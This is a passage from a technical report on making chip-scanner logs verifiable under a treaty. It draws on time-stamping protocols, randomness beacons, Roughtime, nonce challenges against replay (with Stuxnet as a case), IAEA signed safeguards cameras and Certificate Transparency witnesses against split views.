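*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out the internet's standard time-stamping protocol. The protocol relies on a service that both sides trust, which replies with a signed time-stamp token. It does not require linking.

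At 04:20 the example scanner's signing unit sends the service its log head, *h*(520), the name of the hash function and a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The service never sees the records. It checks that it recognises the hash function, that the function is not known to be weak and that the hash has the right length. It then signs a token with these main fields:

| Field | Example |
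|---|---|
| Policy | A number that identifies the service's published rules |
| Hash | SHA-256, *h*(520) |
| Serial number | 88,120, which the service never reuses |
| Time | 04:20:02, universal time |
| Accuracy | 1 second |
| Nonce | The number from the request |

The signing unit checks the signature, the hash and the nonce as soon as the token arrives. Without the nonce, the host could intercept the request and answer it with an old token for the same hash.

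The inspector may not see the token for months. When he does, he recalculates *h*(520) from the log, compares it with the hash in the token and checks the service's signature. He also needs the service's certificate, which must show that the key is for time-stamping only and that the service had not withdrawn it by 04:20. If he finds the service's policy acceptable, he can conclude that it issued the token between 04:20:01 and 04:20:03. He can normally put tokens from two such services in order only if their times differ by more than two seconds, the sum of the services' accuracies.

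A service can retire a key without affecting the tokens it has already signed. But if someone steals the key, the thief can issue tokens with any date, which casts doubt on all the genuine ones. Adams and colleagues suggest either checking the service's own list of the tokens it issued or getting tokens from two services from the start. For a scanner, the two services should be in rival states.

Tokens also limit the damage if someone steals the signing unit's key. A host that extracts the key in June can sign false records dated March, but it can't get March tokens for them. This works only if the log head covers the records' signatures as well as their contents, as the links on Austrian receipts do.

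A token request doesn't name the client, although the client's network address may reveal it. If the example scanner requested a token for every wafer, the service could count the plant's output. Requesting a token every ten minutes, even when the scanner is idle, would prevent this and also date each checkpoint.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compared time-stamping services with public blockchains and other outside records. They think a service may be cheaper and simpler if the parties agree on it before any dispute. States negotiating a treaty could do this by naming the services in the text.

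### Records made too early or submitted too late

A time-stamp token proves only that a record existed by a certain time. Haber and Stornetta therefore advise treating a time-stamp solely as evidence that nobody has back-dated a document.

A host that can sign could prepare Tuesday's records on Monday, all of them with reticle R-04, and submit the log heads at the scheduled times on Tuesday, and every token would be genuine. The host could also hold back true records from Tuesday until Friday, and the tokens would correctly show that the records existed by Friday. The dates inside the records don't establish when the records were made. Barker (2009) explains in *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness* that a date supplied by the signer gives no assurance unless the reader can trust its accuracy.

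An agreement can deal with late records by setting a deadline. If a log head due at 04:20 on Tuesday arrives on Friday, the host has to explain the delay, whatever the records contain. To catch records prepared too early, the inspector needs evidence that they did not exist before a certain time.

Bayer and colleagues state that a document reporting an unpredictable event must have been created after the event. A photograph of a hostage holding that day's newspaper relies on the same principle. A random number is more convenient for a machine, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a randomness beacon that, according to NIST, issues 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each value comes with a sequence number, a time, a signature and the hash of the previous value, so even NIST could not change an old value without detection.

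Suppose the signing unit puts the beacon's 04:10 value in record 501. Every later link in the hash chain depends on that value, so nobody could have computed the link in record 504 before 04:10. The service issued the token for *h*(520), which depends on record 504, by 04:20:03. The unit must therefore have completed record 504 in the ten minutes and three seconds between those times.

Adding a new beacon value every minute would tighten the lower bound with almost no overhead. It would show that record 504 was made no earlier than 04:11. Tightening the upper bound as much would take a time-stamp token every minute, or 1,440 a day.

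Instead of using a beacon, the unit could write each token into the next record, since the host cannot predict the service's signature. The 04:10 token would provide the lower bound on the record's time and the 04:20 token the upper bound. Barker describes a similar scheme with two time-stamps. If both time-stamps came from the same corrupt service, both bounds could be false.

A beacon's operator could also help the host by passing on random bits before publishing them. In the design NIST proposed for the second version of its beacon, each output commits the operator to the random bits in the next one, so the operator must know those bits at least a minute early. The commitment also prevents an operator from choosing its value after seeing another beacon's. The signing unit could therefore safely hash together values from an American and a Chinese beacon, and the host could learn the result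 early only if both operators helped.

Since beacon values are public, the host can check that the value entering the unit isn't a secret instruction from the inspector. The inspector could supply his own nonce instead, as inspectors do with some safeguards cameras, but he would need to be in contact with the unit.

These bounds show when the data were signed, not when the exposure took place. The host could expose a wafer with R-17 at 02:00 and withhold the data from the signing unit until 04:12, and the record would still fall within the ten minutes. A host that controlled the unit could wait for the 04:10 value and then sign 20 false records in two seconds, at ten signatures a second. Barker likewise notes that any signed message may be older than the random value, although the signature must be newer.

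Haber and Stornetta describe an exception, in which time-stamping is part of the event itself. Their example is a telephone switch that needs linking information from the last call before it can connect the next one. A scanner could similarly require the hash of the previous record before exposing a wafer. The manufacturer would have to build this requirement into the exposure hardware, because the host might change the software to skip it.

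### The scanner's own clock

Between tokens, an inspector has only the scanner's clock to tell him when each wafer was on the machine. A clock that is wrong by 20 parts per million, which is ordinary for quartz, gains or loses about 1.7 seconds a day. After 90 days without correction it would be wrong by 156 seconds, or about five records. Ladd and Dansarie (2026), in *Roughtime*, give a formula for the largest possible error. If the last measurement was accurate to *σ* seconds and the clock's rate is wrong by at most a fraction *φ*, then after *d* seconds the error is at most

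*σ* + *dφ*

If a clock starts with an error of at most one second and drifts by at most 20 parts per million, its error after 30 days is at most 1 + 2,592,000 × 0.00002, or about 53 seconds. Drift therefore cannot explain a clock that is six hours slow. The formula assumes that the host hasn't interfered with the clock, for instance by heating the crystal to change its speed, so the clock should be inside the sealed unit with a temperature sensor.

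Chip plants already have reasons to keep their clocks synchronised. Baboud, Li-Baboud and Moyne report that poor synchronisation lowers the quality of the data that plants use to control their processes. SEMI's industry standard, *Specification for Time Synchronization and Definition of the TS-Clock Object*, calls for a common synchronisation protocol and defines a way to read a tool's time and check whether its clock is synchronised. But if the host runs the time server, it can set the server six hours slow, and the scanner, the other tools and the plant's computers would all agree on the wrong time.

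A satellite receiver would have its antenna on the host's roof, where the host could feed it false signals. The IETF, the internet's main standards body, includes this kind of fraud in its list of threats to network clocks. It also lists delaying messages, which is harder to prevent.

A computer that asks a server for the time measures the round trip and assumes that the request and the reply took equally long. Suppose the scanner's clock is correct, each message takes 0.05 seconds to travel, and the host holds the reply for another 0.8 seconds. The round trip takes 0.9 seconds, so the scanner assumes the reply took 0.45 seconds. It actually took 0.85, so the scanner sets its clock 0.4 seconds slow. Repeating the same delay wouldn't increase the error.

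Authentication stops the host from forging or altering the server's reply, but not from delaying it. IETF's *Network Time Security for the Network Time Protocol* gives half the round-trip time as the largest error a delay can cause. With the usual one-second limit on round trips, the error is at most half a second, which hardly matters when records are 30 seconds apart.

Getting the time securely is harder at startup. A unit that has lost the time needs a valid server certificate to get it securely, but can't tell whether the certificate has expired without knowing the time. The IETF suggests saving the time regularly and rejecting any certificate that had already expired at the last saved time. An attacker with the key to an expired certificate could then use it only if it expired after that time.

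### Signed evidence of the time

Even when time is authenticated, a client still depends on the server to give the correct time. Roughtime, the protocol that Ladd and Dansarie describe, lets a client prove to others that a server gave the wrong time. The IESG, the committee that approves internet standards, cleared Roughtime for publication as an experimental protocol in March 2026.

The client sends a nonce, and the server returns a signed reply that depends on the nonce and gives the time with a margin of error. The client hashes the whole reply with a new random number and uses the result as the nonce for the next server. Anyone can then verify that the second server replied after the first. If the first reply gives 04:10 and the second gives 03:10, with margins of a few seconds, the two signed replies prove that at least one server was wrong.

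The client queries at least three servers, run by different organisations, and then queries them again in the same order. The second round is necessary because the first may miss a server whose clock is fast. For example, if the first-round replies are 04:10, 04:10 and 05:10, the times never go backwards, so they reveal no error. When the first server then replies 04:10 again, its time is earlier than the third server's, which shows that the two clocks disagree.

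For the example scanner, the signing unit should store these replies in the log so that the inspector can check them later. It could also derive its first nonce from the latest log head, so that the signed replies would work as time-stamp tokens from three separate organisations. Including them in the next record would also establish the earliest time that record could have been made.

The host could still delay a reply by an hour and leave the unit's clock an hour slow, so the unit has to time its own wait and reject replies that take more than a few seconds. It also needs the servers' public keys in advance, and a way to replace them if a server closes or turns out to be dishonest. Ladd and Dansarie leave the process for judging such cases to others, so a treaty would have to specify one.

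Roughtime uses a single signature scheme, Ed25519, which a large quantum computer could break. Roughtime's designers say a later version will have to replace Ed25519 before such computers arrive.

### Renewing old tokens

Haber and Stornetta point out that a broken hash function casts doubt on every old time-stamp certificate that relied on it, whereas payments a bank has already completed still stand if its signature scheme later fails. They propose renewing certificates by time-stamping the old evidence with a stronger method while the old method is still secure. Nobody could have forged the old certificate at that point, so it remains good evidence of its original date.

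The 1991 paper described renewing only the certificate. A year later, Bayer and colleagues corrected this by including the document in the renewal. Suppose an archive renews the token for *h*(520) but not the records behind it, and someone later finds a false record 504 with the same SHA-256 hash as the true one. The false record would fit both the old token and the new one. The archive must therefore apply the new hash function to the records and the old token together.

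This takes little computing. At 500 bytes a record, 20 years of the example scanner's log would occupy about 10.5 gigabytes, which a laptop could hash in under a minute. One new token could cover a whole year's records and the 52,560 tokens issued at ten-minute intervals that year. The archive also has to keep the old services' certificates and lists of withdrawn keys, because inspectors need them to check the old tokens.

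The inspector should do the renewal from his own copy, because a host with something to hide would benefit if its old log stopped being reliable evidence. If the plant keeps the records on site for secrecy, he has only hashes and can't rehash the contents. At each inspection, he could instead check that the stored log still matches the old hash, then watch the host compute the new one.

Signature schemes can weaken gradually or fail almost at once. RSA signatures are secure only while nobody can factor the large number in the public key into its two primes. Researchers factored a 768-bit challenge number in 2009, a 795-bit one in 2019 and an 829-bit one in 2020. In SP 800-131A, a guide for US agencies, NIST ruled out 1,024-bit keys for new signatures after 2013.

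Such keys were common in 2001, when Adams and colleagues published their protocol. A token signed with one that year and never renewed is now weak evidence, because anyone who factors the key can forge a token with any date. The 2,048-bit keys common today are much harder to factor, but a treaty log may need to last for decades.

Rainbow, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, failed with much less warning. It had been a candidate for a US standard since 2017. In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, Ward Beullens (2022) showed how to recover a private key at the scheme's lowest security level in about two days on a laptop. NIST left Rainbow out when it chose its first quantum-resistant schemes in July 2022.

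If a signature scheme used in a working log failed as Rainbow did, there would be little time to renew the time-stamps. The archive should renew them on a fixed schedule, perhaps every year, instead of waiting for a warning. Each time, it should obtain two tokens signed with unrelated schemes, so that the evidence would still have value if one scheme failed. The signing unit could likewise put two kinds of signature on every record.

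Haber and Stornetta's linked time-stamps constrain dates even without signatures. If every signature scheme in use failed, a log head printed in a newspaper would still fix all the records before it, as long as the hash function remained secure.

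## Nuclear safeguards cameras: challenges against replayed data

Time-stamps help an inspector who reads a log months later, but they are less useful for checking what a machine is doing now, because the host may send genuine old data. Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in the late 2000s, carried out the best-known replay of this kind. The plant's centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed, and a rise in gas pressure can damage them. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that an early version of Stuxnet took over controllers that each managed the valves and pressure sensors of up to 984 centrifuges. The software placed itself between the controller's normal program and the electrical signals. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings before the attack and replayed them in a loop during it, so operators in the control room saw normal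 readings.

How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) report in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and they consider Stuxnet a possible cause. Langner points out that outsiders don't know how many controllers it infected.

Signatures alone would not have prevented the deception. If each pressure sensor had signed its readings, the software could have recorded 21 seconds of signed readings and replayed them, and the old signatures would still have been valid. If the controller had signed the readings instead, it would have put new signatures on the old readings.

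Unlike the attackers at Natanz, who were outsiders deceiving the plant's owner, a scanner's host would be trying to deceive outsiders and would have much better access to the equipment. Record numbers already reveal a copied record within the example scanner's log, but the host can also replay an entire earlier answer. Suppose an inspector asks at 04:12:45, over a remote link, for the latest log head. The host could send the signed log head from 04:11:30, which covers records only up to 503, concealing the two R-17 wafers in records 504 and 505.

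### Asking with a random number

To prevent this, the inspector includes a nonce in his question:

1. His computer generates a random number *N* of 256 bits, notes the time and sends *N* to the signing unit through the host's network.
2. The unit combines *N* with its own identity, the log head, the record number from its monotonic counter, the cumulative exposure count and the time, and signs them all together.
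3. The inspector checks the signature, confirms that the answer contains *N* and rejects it if it took more than a few seconds.
4. He compares the other values with the log and with the answer from his last visit.

At 04:12:45 the signed part of the answer would be

(*N*, scanner's identity, *h*(505), 505, 50,500, 04:12:46)

The answer from 04:11:30 contains a different nonce, so the host cannot reuse it. The host also cannot make the unit sign *h*(503) again if the unit has a counter that cannot go backwards.

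The nonce has to be unpredictable because the host controls the cable and can query the unit itself. If the inspector always used the date, the host could send Friday's nonce on Monday, save the answer, run the scanner all week and present the saved answer on Friday. If the nonce were too short, the host could collect answers to every possible value in advance. At ten signatures a second, collecting answers to all of the roughly one million 20-bit nonces would take 29 hours. The time in the answer might expose either trick, but only if the unit's clock was reliable.

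The host has reason to distrust the nonce, which might carry a secret command to a rigged unit. It could pick a random number *b*, pass *H*(*N*, *b*) to the unit in place of *N*, and tell the inspector what *b* was. The inspector can repeat the calculation, so he still knows that the unit answered after he asked, but he no longer controls the number that reaches the unit.

The unit should also write the nonce into the log, in an entry much like the zero-value receipts that Austrian officials can demand. The nonce then sets an earliest time for every later record, as a public random value does.

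### Nonces, time stamps and shared markers

Remote attestation methods let a device prove its condition to someone at a distance. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), which offers guidance and is not a formal standard, describes three ways to show that such evidence is recent. In the third, a distributor regularly sends all the devices and inspectors a marker called an epoch ID.

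| | Time stamp | Nonce | Shared marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signing unit adds | The time on its clock | The inspector's random number | The latest marker |
| Trusted clock | In the unit | With the inspector | With the distributor |
| Messages for each answer | One | Two | One, plus the regular markers |
| The inspector keeps | No list | Each nonce until the answer arrives | The last few markers |
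| The host can try to | Shift the unit's clock | Delay or refuse the answer | Delay or withhold markers |

*Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) reports that current systems commonly use nonces. Nonces suit an inspector's visit, because the inspector brings their own clock and needs only one answer. Shared markers would suit an inspectorate watching 1,000 scanners remotely, because it could send them all the same value every minute.

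Markers reach different plants at different times, so the inspector has to accept several recent ones. If a new marker goes out every minute and can take two minutes to arrive, he must accept roughly the last three. The host could then present an answer up to three minutes old as current, which could conceal six wafers. If the host could also delay the inspector's markers by an hour, the inspector might accept an answer that left out 120 wafers. He should therefore receive the markers by a route that the host doesn't control.

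*Epoch Markers* (Fossati, Pan and Bormann, 2025) proposes a common format for markers, which may contain a clock time, a random value or a time-stamp token. The July 2026 version (IETF, 2026), which was still a draft, allows a marker to serve as the nonce in a challenge.

A nonce shows that the unit signed the answer after the question, but the data in the answer may be much older. RFC 9334 gives a way to limit their age even if the two clocks disagree:

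age ≤ (time checked − time asked) + (time signed − time recorded)

The inspector measures the first difference on his clock, and the unit measures the second on its own. Suppose he sends the challenge at 04:12:45 and checks the answer at 04:12:47. The unit's clock is six hours slow, so it dates record 505 to 22:12:30 and its answer to 22:12:46. The upper limit on the record's age is 2 + 16 = 18 seconds, and its true age is 17 seconds. The six-hour error cancels out because it affects both of the unit's times equally.

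The calculation relies on the unit to report its own delay accurately. It also starts only when the unit receives the data, so, like a time-stamp, it cannot show whether the host held the data back before then.

### A fresh answer about an old log

Suppose the host disconnects the signing unit from the exposure hardware just after record 503 and keeps the scanner running. At 14:00 the inspector sends a nonce. Within a second he receives an answer containing his nonce, *h*(503), a count of 50,300, the correct time and a valid signature.

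The answer is fresh and every value in it is true. It proves that the unit was working at 14:00 and that its latest record was number 503. But it doesn't show whether the scanner had stood idle since 04:11:30 or had made 1,177 unlogged wafer exposures, enough to finish 14 wafers at 80 exposures each. Challenging the unit every minute wouldn't help, because each answer would still give 503 as the latest record.

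An inspector in the plant can check for unlogged wafers by sending two nonces ten minutes apart while he sees the scanner working at full speed. The record number should rise by 20 and the exposure count by 2,000. If they don't, the scanner is processing wafers that aren't being logged. A remote inspector would need another way to observe the scanner.

### Cameras that sign their pictures

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses cameras to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) lists about 1,000 cameras at 170 sites, and the agency has since reported more than 1,400. A camera must take pictures often enough to capture any movement of nuclear material at least twice, so that inspectors can tell which way it went. A camera at a scanner's loading door would have to take pictures in quick succession, because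 a wafer might pass through in a few seconds.

The camera that the IAEA planned to install from 2012 can take one picture a second. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012), the camera signs and then encrypts each picture before sending it out. It keeps a copy on a memory card, and equipment in a sealed cabinet collects other copies. The inspectorate certifies the camera's public key. If anyone opens the housing, the camera destroys its secret keys and can no longer sign pictures.

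The IAEA says the same tamper-detecting core protects the image sensor and the keys. Otherwise, a host that could reach the wire between them could feed in a recorded picture and have it signed. The corresponding sensors in a scanner are spread through a machine the size of a bus, which is too large to seal in one small box.

To protect the pictures against replay, the IAEA also includes a counter or time value in the signed data, so an old picture has an old value. The camera also sends health messages with details such as its temperature, battery level, storage space and any sign of tampering. Technicians normally review these messages every day for cameras with a remote connection, though the review may be up to three working days late.

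Health messages would be useful for a scanner's signing unit, but they can also help a host evade monitoring. In the IAEA's example, a host that learned a camera's backup battery was failing would know when cutting the main power would stop the camera. The agency therefore keeps such messages encrypted until the repair is made. The Soviet Union would have refused this for seismic stations on its territory, and a chip plant might refuse it too. A compromise would be to let the plant decrypt each message after the repair, if it accepted having a few unreadable messages in the meantime.

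### A photograph in front of the lens

All this protection starts at the image sensor. If somebody holds a photograph of an undisturbed room in front of the lens, the camera takes a new picture of the photograph and signs it correctly, with the right time and number. *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, by Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues, suggests placing several cameras so that each can see another. In 2011 the IAEA was also developing a laser range finder to detect tampering in front of the lens. It would presumably detect a photograph because the photograph would be much closer than the wall it showed.

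Baldwin and colleagues at Sandia also built a challenge that acts on the scene itself. Their camera was meant to sit outside a radioactive room, with mirrors carrying the image to it, which gives a cheat more places to insert a false picture. They set up a two-metre version on a laboratory bench and pointed it at a toolbox. Small lamps near the camera could shine a spot of light on the toolbox at any of four wavelengths. A single blue spot was visible to the naked eye in a brightly lit room, and software would need much less light to detect it. Their slides show the scene with and without the spot, and the difference between the two pictures.

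In a real system, the inspector's equipment would choose the colour, brightness, timing and position of the light at random and check the signed pictures for the same pattern. The team had not yet built the random control or the automatic check, so the experiment showed only that the camera could detect the light.

Where the light enters also matters. Baldwin, Sweatt and Thomas, in *Standoff Video Surveillance for High Radiation Applications*, point out that a light added at the far end of the mirrors proves only that nobody has interfered with the path from there to the camera. A light that falls on the objects in the room also tests whether the camera is looking at them. They designed two identical light paths with a switch between them to compare a real scene with an imitation.

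### How much randomness is enough

In *Using Visual Challenges to Verify the Integrity of Security Cameras*, Valente and Cárdenas put a screen in the camera's view and display random text or a QR code that changes every few seconds. They explain that a lamp that only switches on and off is too simple, because an attacker can save one picture with the lamp on and one with it off, then show whichever the inspector expects.

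A QR code either decodes correctly or fails, so a wrong code, or several unreadable ones in a row, raises an alarm. Text recognition makes small mistakes even on genuine pictures. For this case Valente and Cárdenas keep a running score:

*S*(*k*) = max(0, *S*(*k* − 1) + *ε*(*k*) − *δ*)

Here *ε*(*k*) is the error in reading challenge *k*, and *δ* is an allowance slightly above the usual error. If the software normally misreads 5 per cent of the characters and *δ* is 0.06, the score stays close to zero. A replayed picture with old text might have an error of 0.9, which would add 0.84 to the score each time and bring it to 2.52 after three challenges.

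They also consider an attacker who pastes the current challenge onto old footage. This is fairly easy if the challenge appears on a screen in the corner of the room. Light on real objects seems harder to fake because it produces shadows and reflections, but a host could calculate these because light adds up. Suppose the inspector can light any of 16 spots in any of four colours. The host photographs the empty room once in the dark and once for each of the 64 combinations of spot and colour. It can then calculate the picture for any mixture by adding these together.

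A modern graphics card could do this in milliseconds, and the host could show the result on a screen in front of the lens. At one picture a second, the light would therefore expose a simple recording but might not expose a fake made by a well-equipped state. Baldwin and colleagues' statement that their methods easily expose an inserted image is too optimistic for this kind of opponent.

*Analog Video Authentication and Seal Verification Equipment Development* (Weeks, Phillips and colleagues, 2012) describes a sealed clock placed in the camera's view, designed for older analogue cameras that can't sign their pictures. The clock's lights display the time and a code calculated from it with a secret key. A looped recording would show old times, and nobody without the key could calculate the code for a new time.

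An opponent could still film the clock with a second camera and copy the display into a false scene. The team therefore put the lights in tubes, so that from 15 feet away the whole display was visible only within an 18-inch circle. In testing, this made the clock hard to line up with its camera, although the software could still read it. In a field trial, the host's rules forbade connecting a computer to the clock once the host had approved it, so the inspectors had to type in its 128-bit key by hand, which risked mistakes and leaks. A chip plant would probably have similar rules for equipment near its scanners.

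### Secret changes to a process

Control engineers have a related defence against replay, often called physical watermarking. The controller adds a small random change, *w*, to each command and checks whether the sensor readings respond. If *w* is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the reading normally changes by 2*w*, the average product of *w* and the change in the reading is about 2 for live readings. It is about 0 for recorded readings, because they respond to earlier values of *w*. Larger values of *w* reveal a replay sooner but disturb the process more.

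The 21-second loop of recorded readings that Stuxnet replayed at Natanz would have failed such a test only if a separate device had chosen the changes and checked the response. Stuxnet had taken over the controller and could have read any secret stored there.

A scanner's signing unit could request a 0.1 per cent change in dose on randomly chosen fields, which is 0.03 mJ/cm² at the example scanner's dose of 30 mJ/cm², and then check for those changes in a light sensor's signal. A recording from an earlier wafer would have the changes on the wrong fields. But the method works best when a cheating host doesn't know which fields were chosen. Here the host's machine has to make the changes, so the host would know the fields and could generate a false sensor signal to match.

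### A test pattern on a wafer

A physical result is harder to fake than a signal. The inspector could bring a coated wafer with his own mark on it and choose a random subset of its 100 fields for the scanner to expose. There are 2^100 possible subsets, or about 10^30, so the host could not have printed the right pattern of fields in advance.

Suppose the inspector does this after record 505 and picks 47 fields. He sends the list to the signing unit with a nonce and watches the wafer go into the machine. Afterwards he asks for a signed answer and has the wafer developed. The log should contain one new record, number 506, with the list and a count of 50,547, and the wafer should show the same 47 fields. If the test uses reticle R-17 and the inspector knows its pattern, he can also check the printed pattern to see whether the record names the right reticle, since signatures can't detect a false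 label.

The closest precedent comes from *Spent Fuel NDA Project* (Baldwin, 2014), which considers instruments that measure radiation from used reactor fuel. If only the electronics are in a sealed box, the host could replace the detector with a signal generator, and the box would sign the false data. Baldwin recommends keeping the instrument on at all times and, when the natural signal between measurements is weak, exposing it to a known radiation source under automatic control. A scanner could similarly print a test wafer between production lots. One a day would take about 30 seconds of exposure time, plus the work of developing and examining the wafer.

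A successful test proves that the machine exposed the test wafer after the inspector's challenge and that a correct record reached the log. It would catch a broken connection, a relabelled reticle or software that always counted too few fields. It does not show whether the wafers before and after were logged correctly. A host with a hidden switch could connect the signing unit for the test and disconnect it afterwards. Unannounced tests would make this less convenient, but if the host had ten minutes to respond, it could finish an unlogged wafer and reconnect the unit in that time.

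Inspectors may also be able to look for altered equipment by comparing machines. Berkeley Lab's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists papers from December 2025 and January 2026 on differential fuzz testing, which involves giving similar devices unusual inputs and comparing their responses. Inspectors could give two scanners of the same model the same unusual patterns and doses. Any difference between their records might come from changed software or just from uneven wear.

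### Recordings withheld in Iran

None of these checks works if the host stops cooperating. In February 2021 Iran began withholding the recordings from some of the IAEA's cameras. The cameras continued to run, but Iran said it would hand over the recordings only if the United States lifted sanctions. In June 2022 it removed 27 cameras.

Inspectors call an unbroken chain of verification "continuity of knowledge". Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* explains that the chain breaks once someone removes the cameras or breaks the seals. It gives the example of North Korea, which expelled inspectors in 2009. Outsiders now have to judge that country's programme from satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data. In Iran, the IAEA knew exactly which cameras had gone and when, but could not tell from this how many centrifuges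 Iran had made since.

Recordings that a host withholds can still be useful later. If a chip plant refused to hand over its log for 90 days but left the signing unit connected, the inspector could eventually check all 259,200 records against his last checkpoint. If the plant removed the unit for those 90 days, no signed records would exist for that period. The scanner could have exposed any number of wafers up to 259,200, and reconnecting the unit would not narrow the range. The inspector would have to count the wafers and chips he could find and start a new log from there.

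## Web certificate logs: two versions of one history

A host that controls the signing key can keep two logs and show each to a different inspector, which is called a split view. Suppose an inspector from Brazil has found a chip from lot B, so he expects record 504 to name reticle R-17. An inspector from Japan has no such evidence. The host writes one version of record 504 with R-17 for the Brazilian inspector and another with R-04 for the Japanese inspector, then continues both chains from there. Each inspector finds valid signatures, matching hashes and a rising count, and on each visit he sees an extension of the version he already has. Nonces don't help, because the host can sign a fresh answer for either chain. A time-stamping service would also accept both log heads.

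A signing unit with a working monotonic counter would prevent this, but if the host had extracted the key, the inspectors would find out only by comparing what they had received. The public logs of website certificates have the same weakness.

### Certificate Transparency

A website certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular domain, such as a bank's. Browsers trust hundreds of organisations, called certificate authorities, to issue these certificates. If one of them gives a criminal a certificate for the bank's domain, the criminal can impersonate the bank's site.

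Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, proposed public logs to expose such certificates. An authority submits each certificate to a log, which returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. Browsers reject certificates that lack these promises, so authorities have to log what they issue, and the bank can watch the logs for certificates it never requested. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, cites Symantec, whose rogue certificates appeared in the logs.

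A log's operator might collude with an authority, so outsiders must be able to check the log too. With a hash chain, checking one certificate would mean downloading every later entry. The logs instead use a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains.

### A tree over eight records

Let *M*(504) be the hash of record 504, and *M*(503–504) the hash of *M*(503) and *M*(504) together. A tree over records 501 to 508 then has four levels:

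| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Single records | *M*(501), *M*(502), *M*(503), *M*(504), *M*(505), *M*(506), *M*(507), *M*(508) |
| Pairs | *M*(501–502), *M*(503–504), *M*(505–506), *M*(507–508) |
| Fours | *M*(501–504), *M*(505–508) |
| Root | *M*(501–508) |

The root depends on all eight records and their order, so it can serve as the log head. The web standard puts one byte in front of each record and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

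To prove that record 504 is in the log, the host sends the record and three hashes: *M*(503), *M*(501–502) and *M*(505–508). The inspector hashes the record to get *M*(504) and then calculates

*M*(503–504) = *H*(*M*(503), *M*(504))

*M*(501–504) = *H*(*M*(501–502), *M*(503–504))

*M*(501–508) = *H*(*M*(501–504), *M*(505–508))

If the result equals the signed root, the record is in the log. This is called an inclusion proof. The host's ordinary computer can prepare the proof, because a false one would not produce the right root.

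A consistency proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose the inspector took a copy of the root when the log ended at record 506. That root was *H*(*M*(501–504), *M*(505–506)). The host now sends *M*(501–504), *M*(505–506) and *M*(507–508). The inspector combines the first two and checks the result against his copy. He then calculates

*M*(501–508) = *H*(*M*(501–504), *H*(*M*(505–506), *M*(507–508)))

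and compares it with the new root. If the host had changed record 504 in the meantime, *M*(501–504) would be different, and no three hashes would give both roots.

The proofs grow very slowly as the log gets longer. A year of the example scanner's log has 1,051,200 records, and an inclusion proof needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most 22, or 704 bytes. Resending the full chain at 500 bytes a record would take about 526 megabytes. A laptop could handle that easily, so for a single scanner the main benefit of the proofs is that the host can prove one record is in the log without showing the others.

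### Comparing log heads

As Treitz notes, a consistency proof compares a log only with what the same reader saw before. It therefore doesn't reveal a split view to an inspector who works alone. The Brazilian and Japanese inspectors could each receive valid proofs for years while seeing different versions of the log.

The inspectors would discover the fraud by exchanging log heads. Two signed heads with the same number of records but different roots prove that the log has split. If the record counts differ, the inspectors can ask the host for a consistency proof, which it can't produce. An agreement should set a deadline for the proof.

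Laurie and colleagues expected a log's readers to exchange heads but left the method to a later document. According to *Fortress* (2026), existing systems rely on either these exchanges or a bulletin board that everyone trusts.

Independent witnesses can do the comparison routinely. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness stores the last head it signed for each log. When it receives a new head, it checks the consistency proof and adds its signature only if the new log extends the old one. Readers accept a head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

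Suppose a treaty names five witnesses in different states and requires four signatures. To present a split view, the host would need four signatures on each version, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. If the treaty required only three signatures, one corrupt witness would be enough.

All the inspectors have to rely on the same witnesses. If American inspectors accepted signatures from American witnesses and Chinese inspectors from Chinese ones, the host could show each group a different log. The witnesses should also be independent of one another. Transparency.dev describes a network of 15 witness devices with custodians around the world, but a single team, TrustFabric, vouches for all of them with its reputation.

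Witnesses would see the number of records and could infer the plant's output from it. To hide that output, the signing unit would have to keep adding entries at the normal rate while the scanner was idle.

### Logs that failed

In May 2016 a split view appeared by accident. Edgecombe (2016), in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key*, reported that the certificate authority Izenpe was running two logs with one signing key. Edgecombe had submitted a certificate to the test log and received a promise, which browsers would accept as coming from the production log. More than 24 hours later, the production log still did not contain the certificate.

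Andrew Ayer, who runs a service that monitors the logs, confirmed the problem. He argued that the system would be worthless if an operator could explain away a conflicting head by saying it came from another log. Izenpe admitted the mistake and shut down the test log, but four days after the report, Sleevi (2016) announced in *Upcoming CT Log Removal* that Chrome would stop accepting the production log for new certificates. A scanner's host could likewise claim that a conflicting head came from a log for test wafers, so each signing key should belong to only one log.

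The log Yeti 2022 failed because one bit was wrong. In June 2021 Ayer's monitor downloaded 65,569,149 entries and found that they did not produce the root the log had signed. agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) traces the error to a flipped bit in the hash of one entry, probably caused by faulty hardware or a cosmic ray. The log had to close because the operator could not find another entry that matched the wrong hash, and signing a corrected root for the same number of entries would have created a split view.

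Web users noticed nothing, because browsers require promises from more than one log. A scanner with one signing unit would have no such backup, but a second unit with its own key could keep a separate log of the same exposures. The monitor found the error only because it had every entry. No outsider could repeat that check if a plant kept most of its records secret, so the signing unit should calculate each root twice before signing it.

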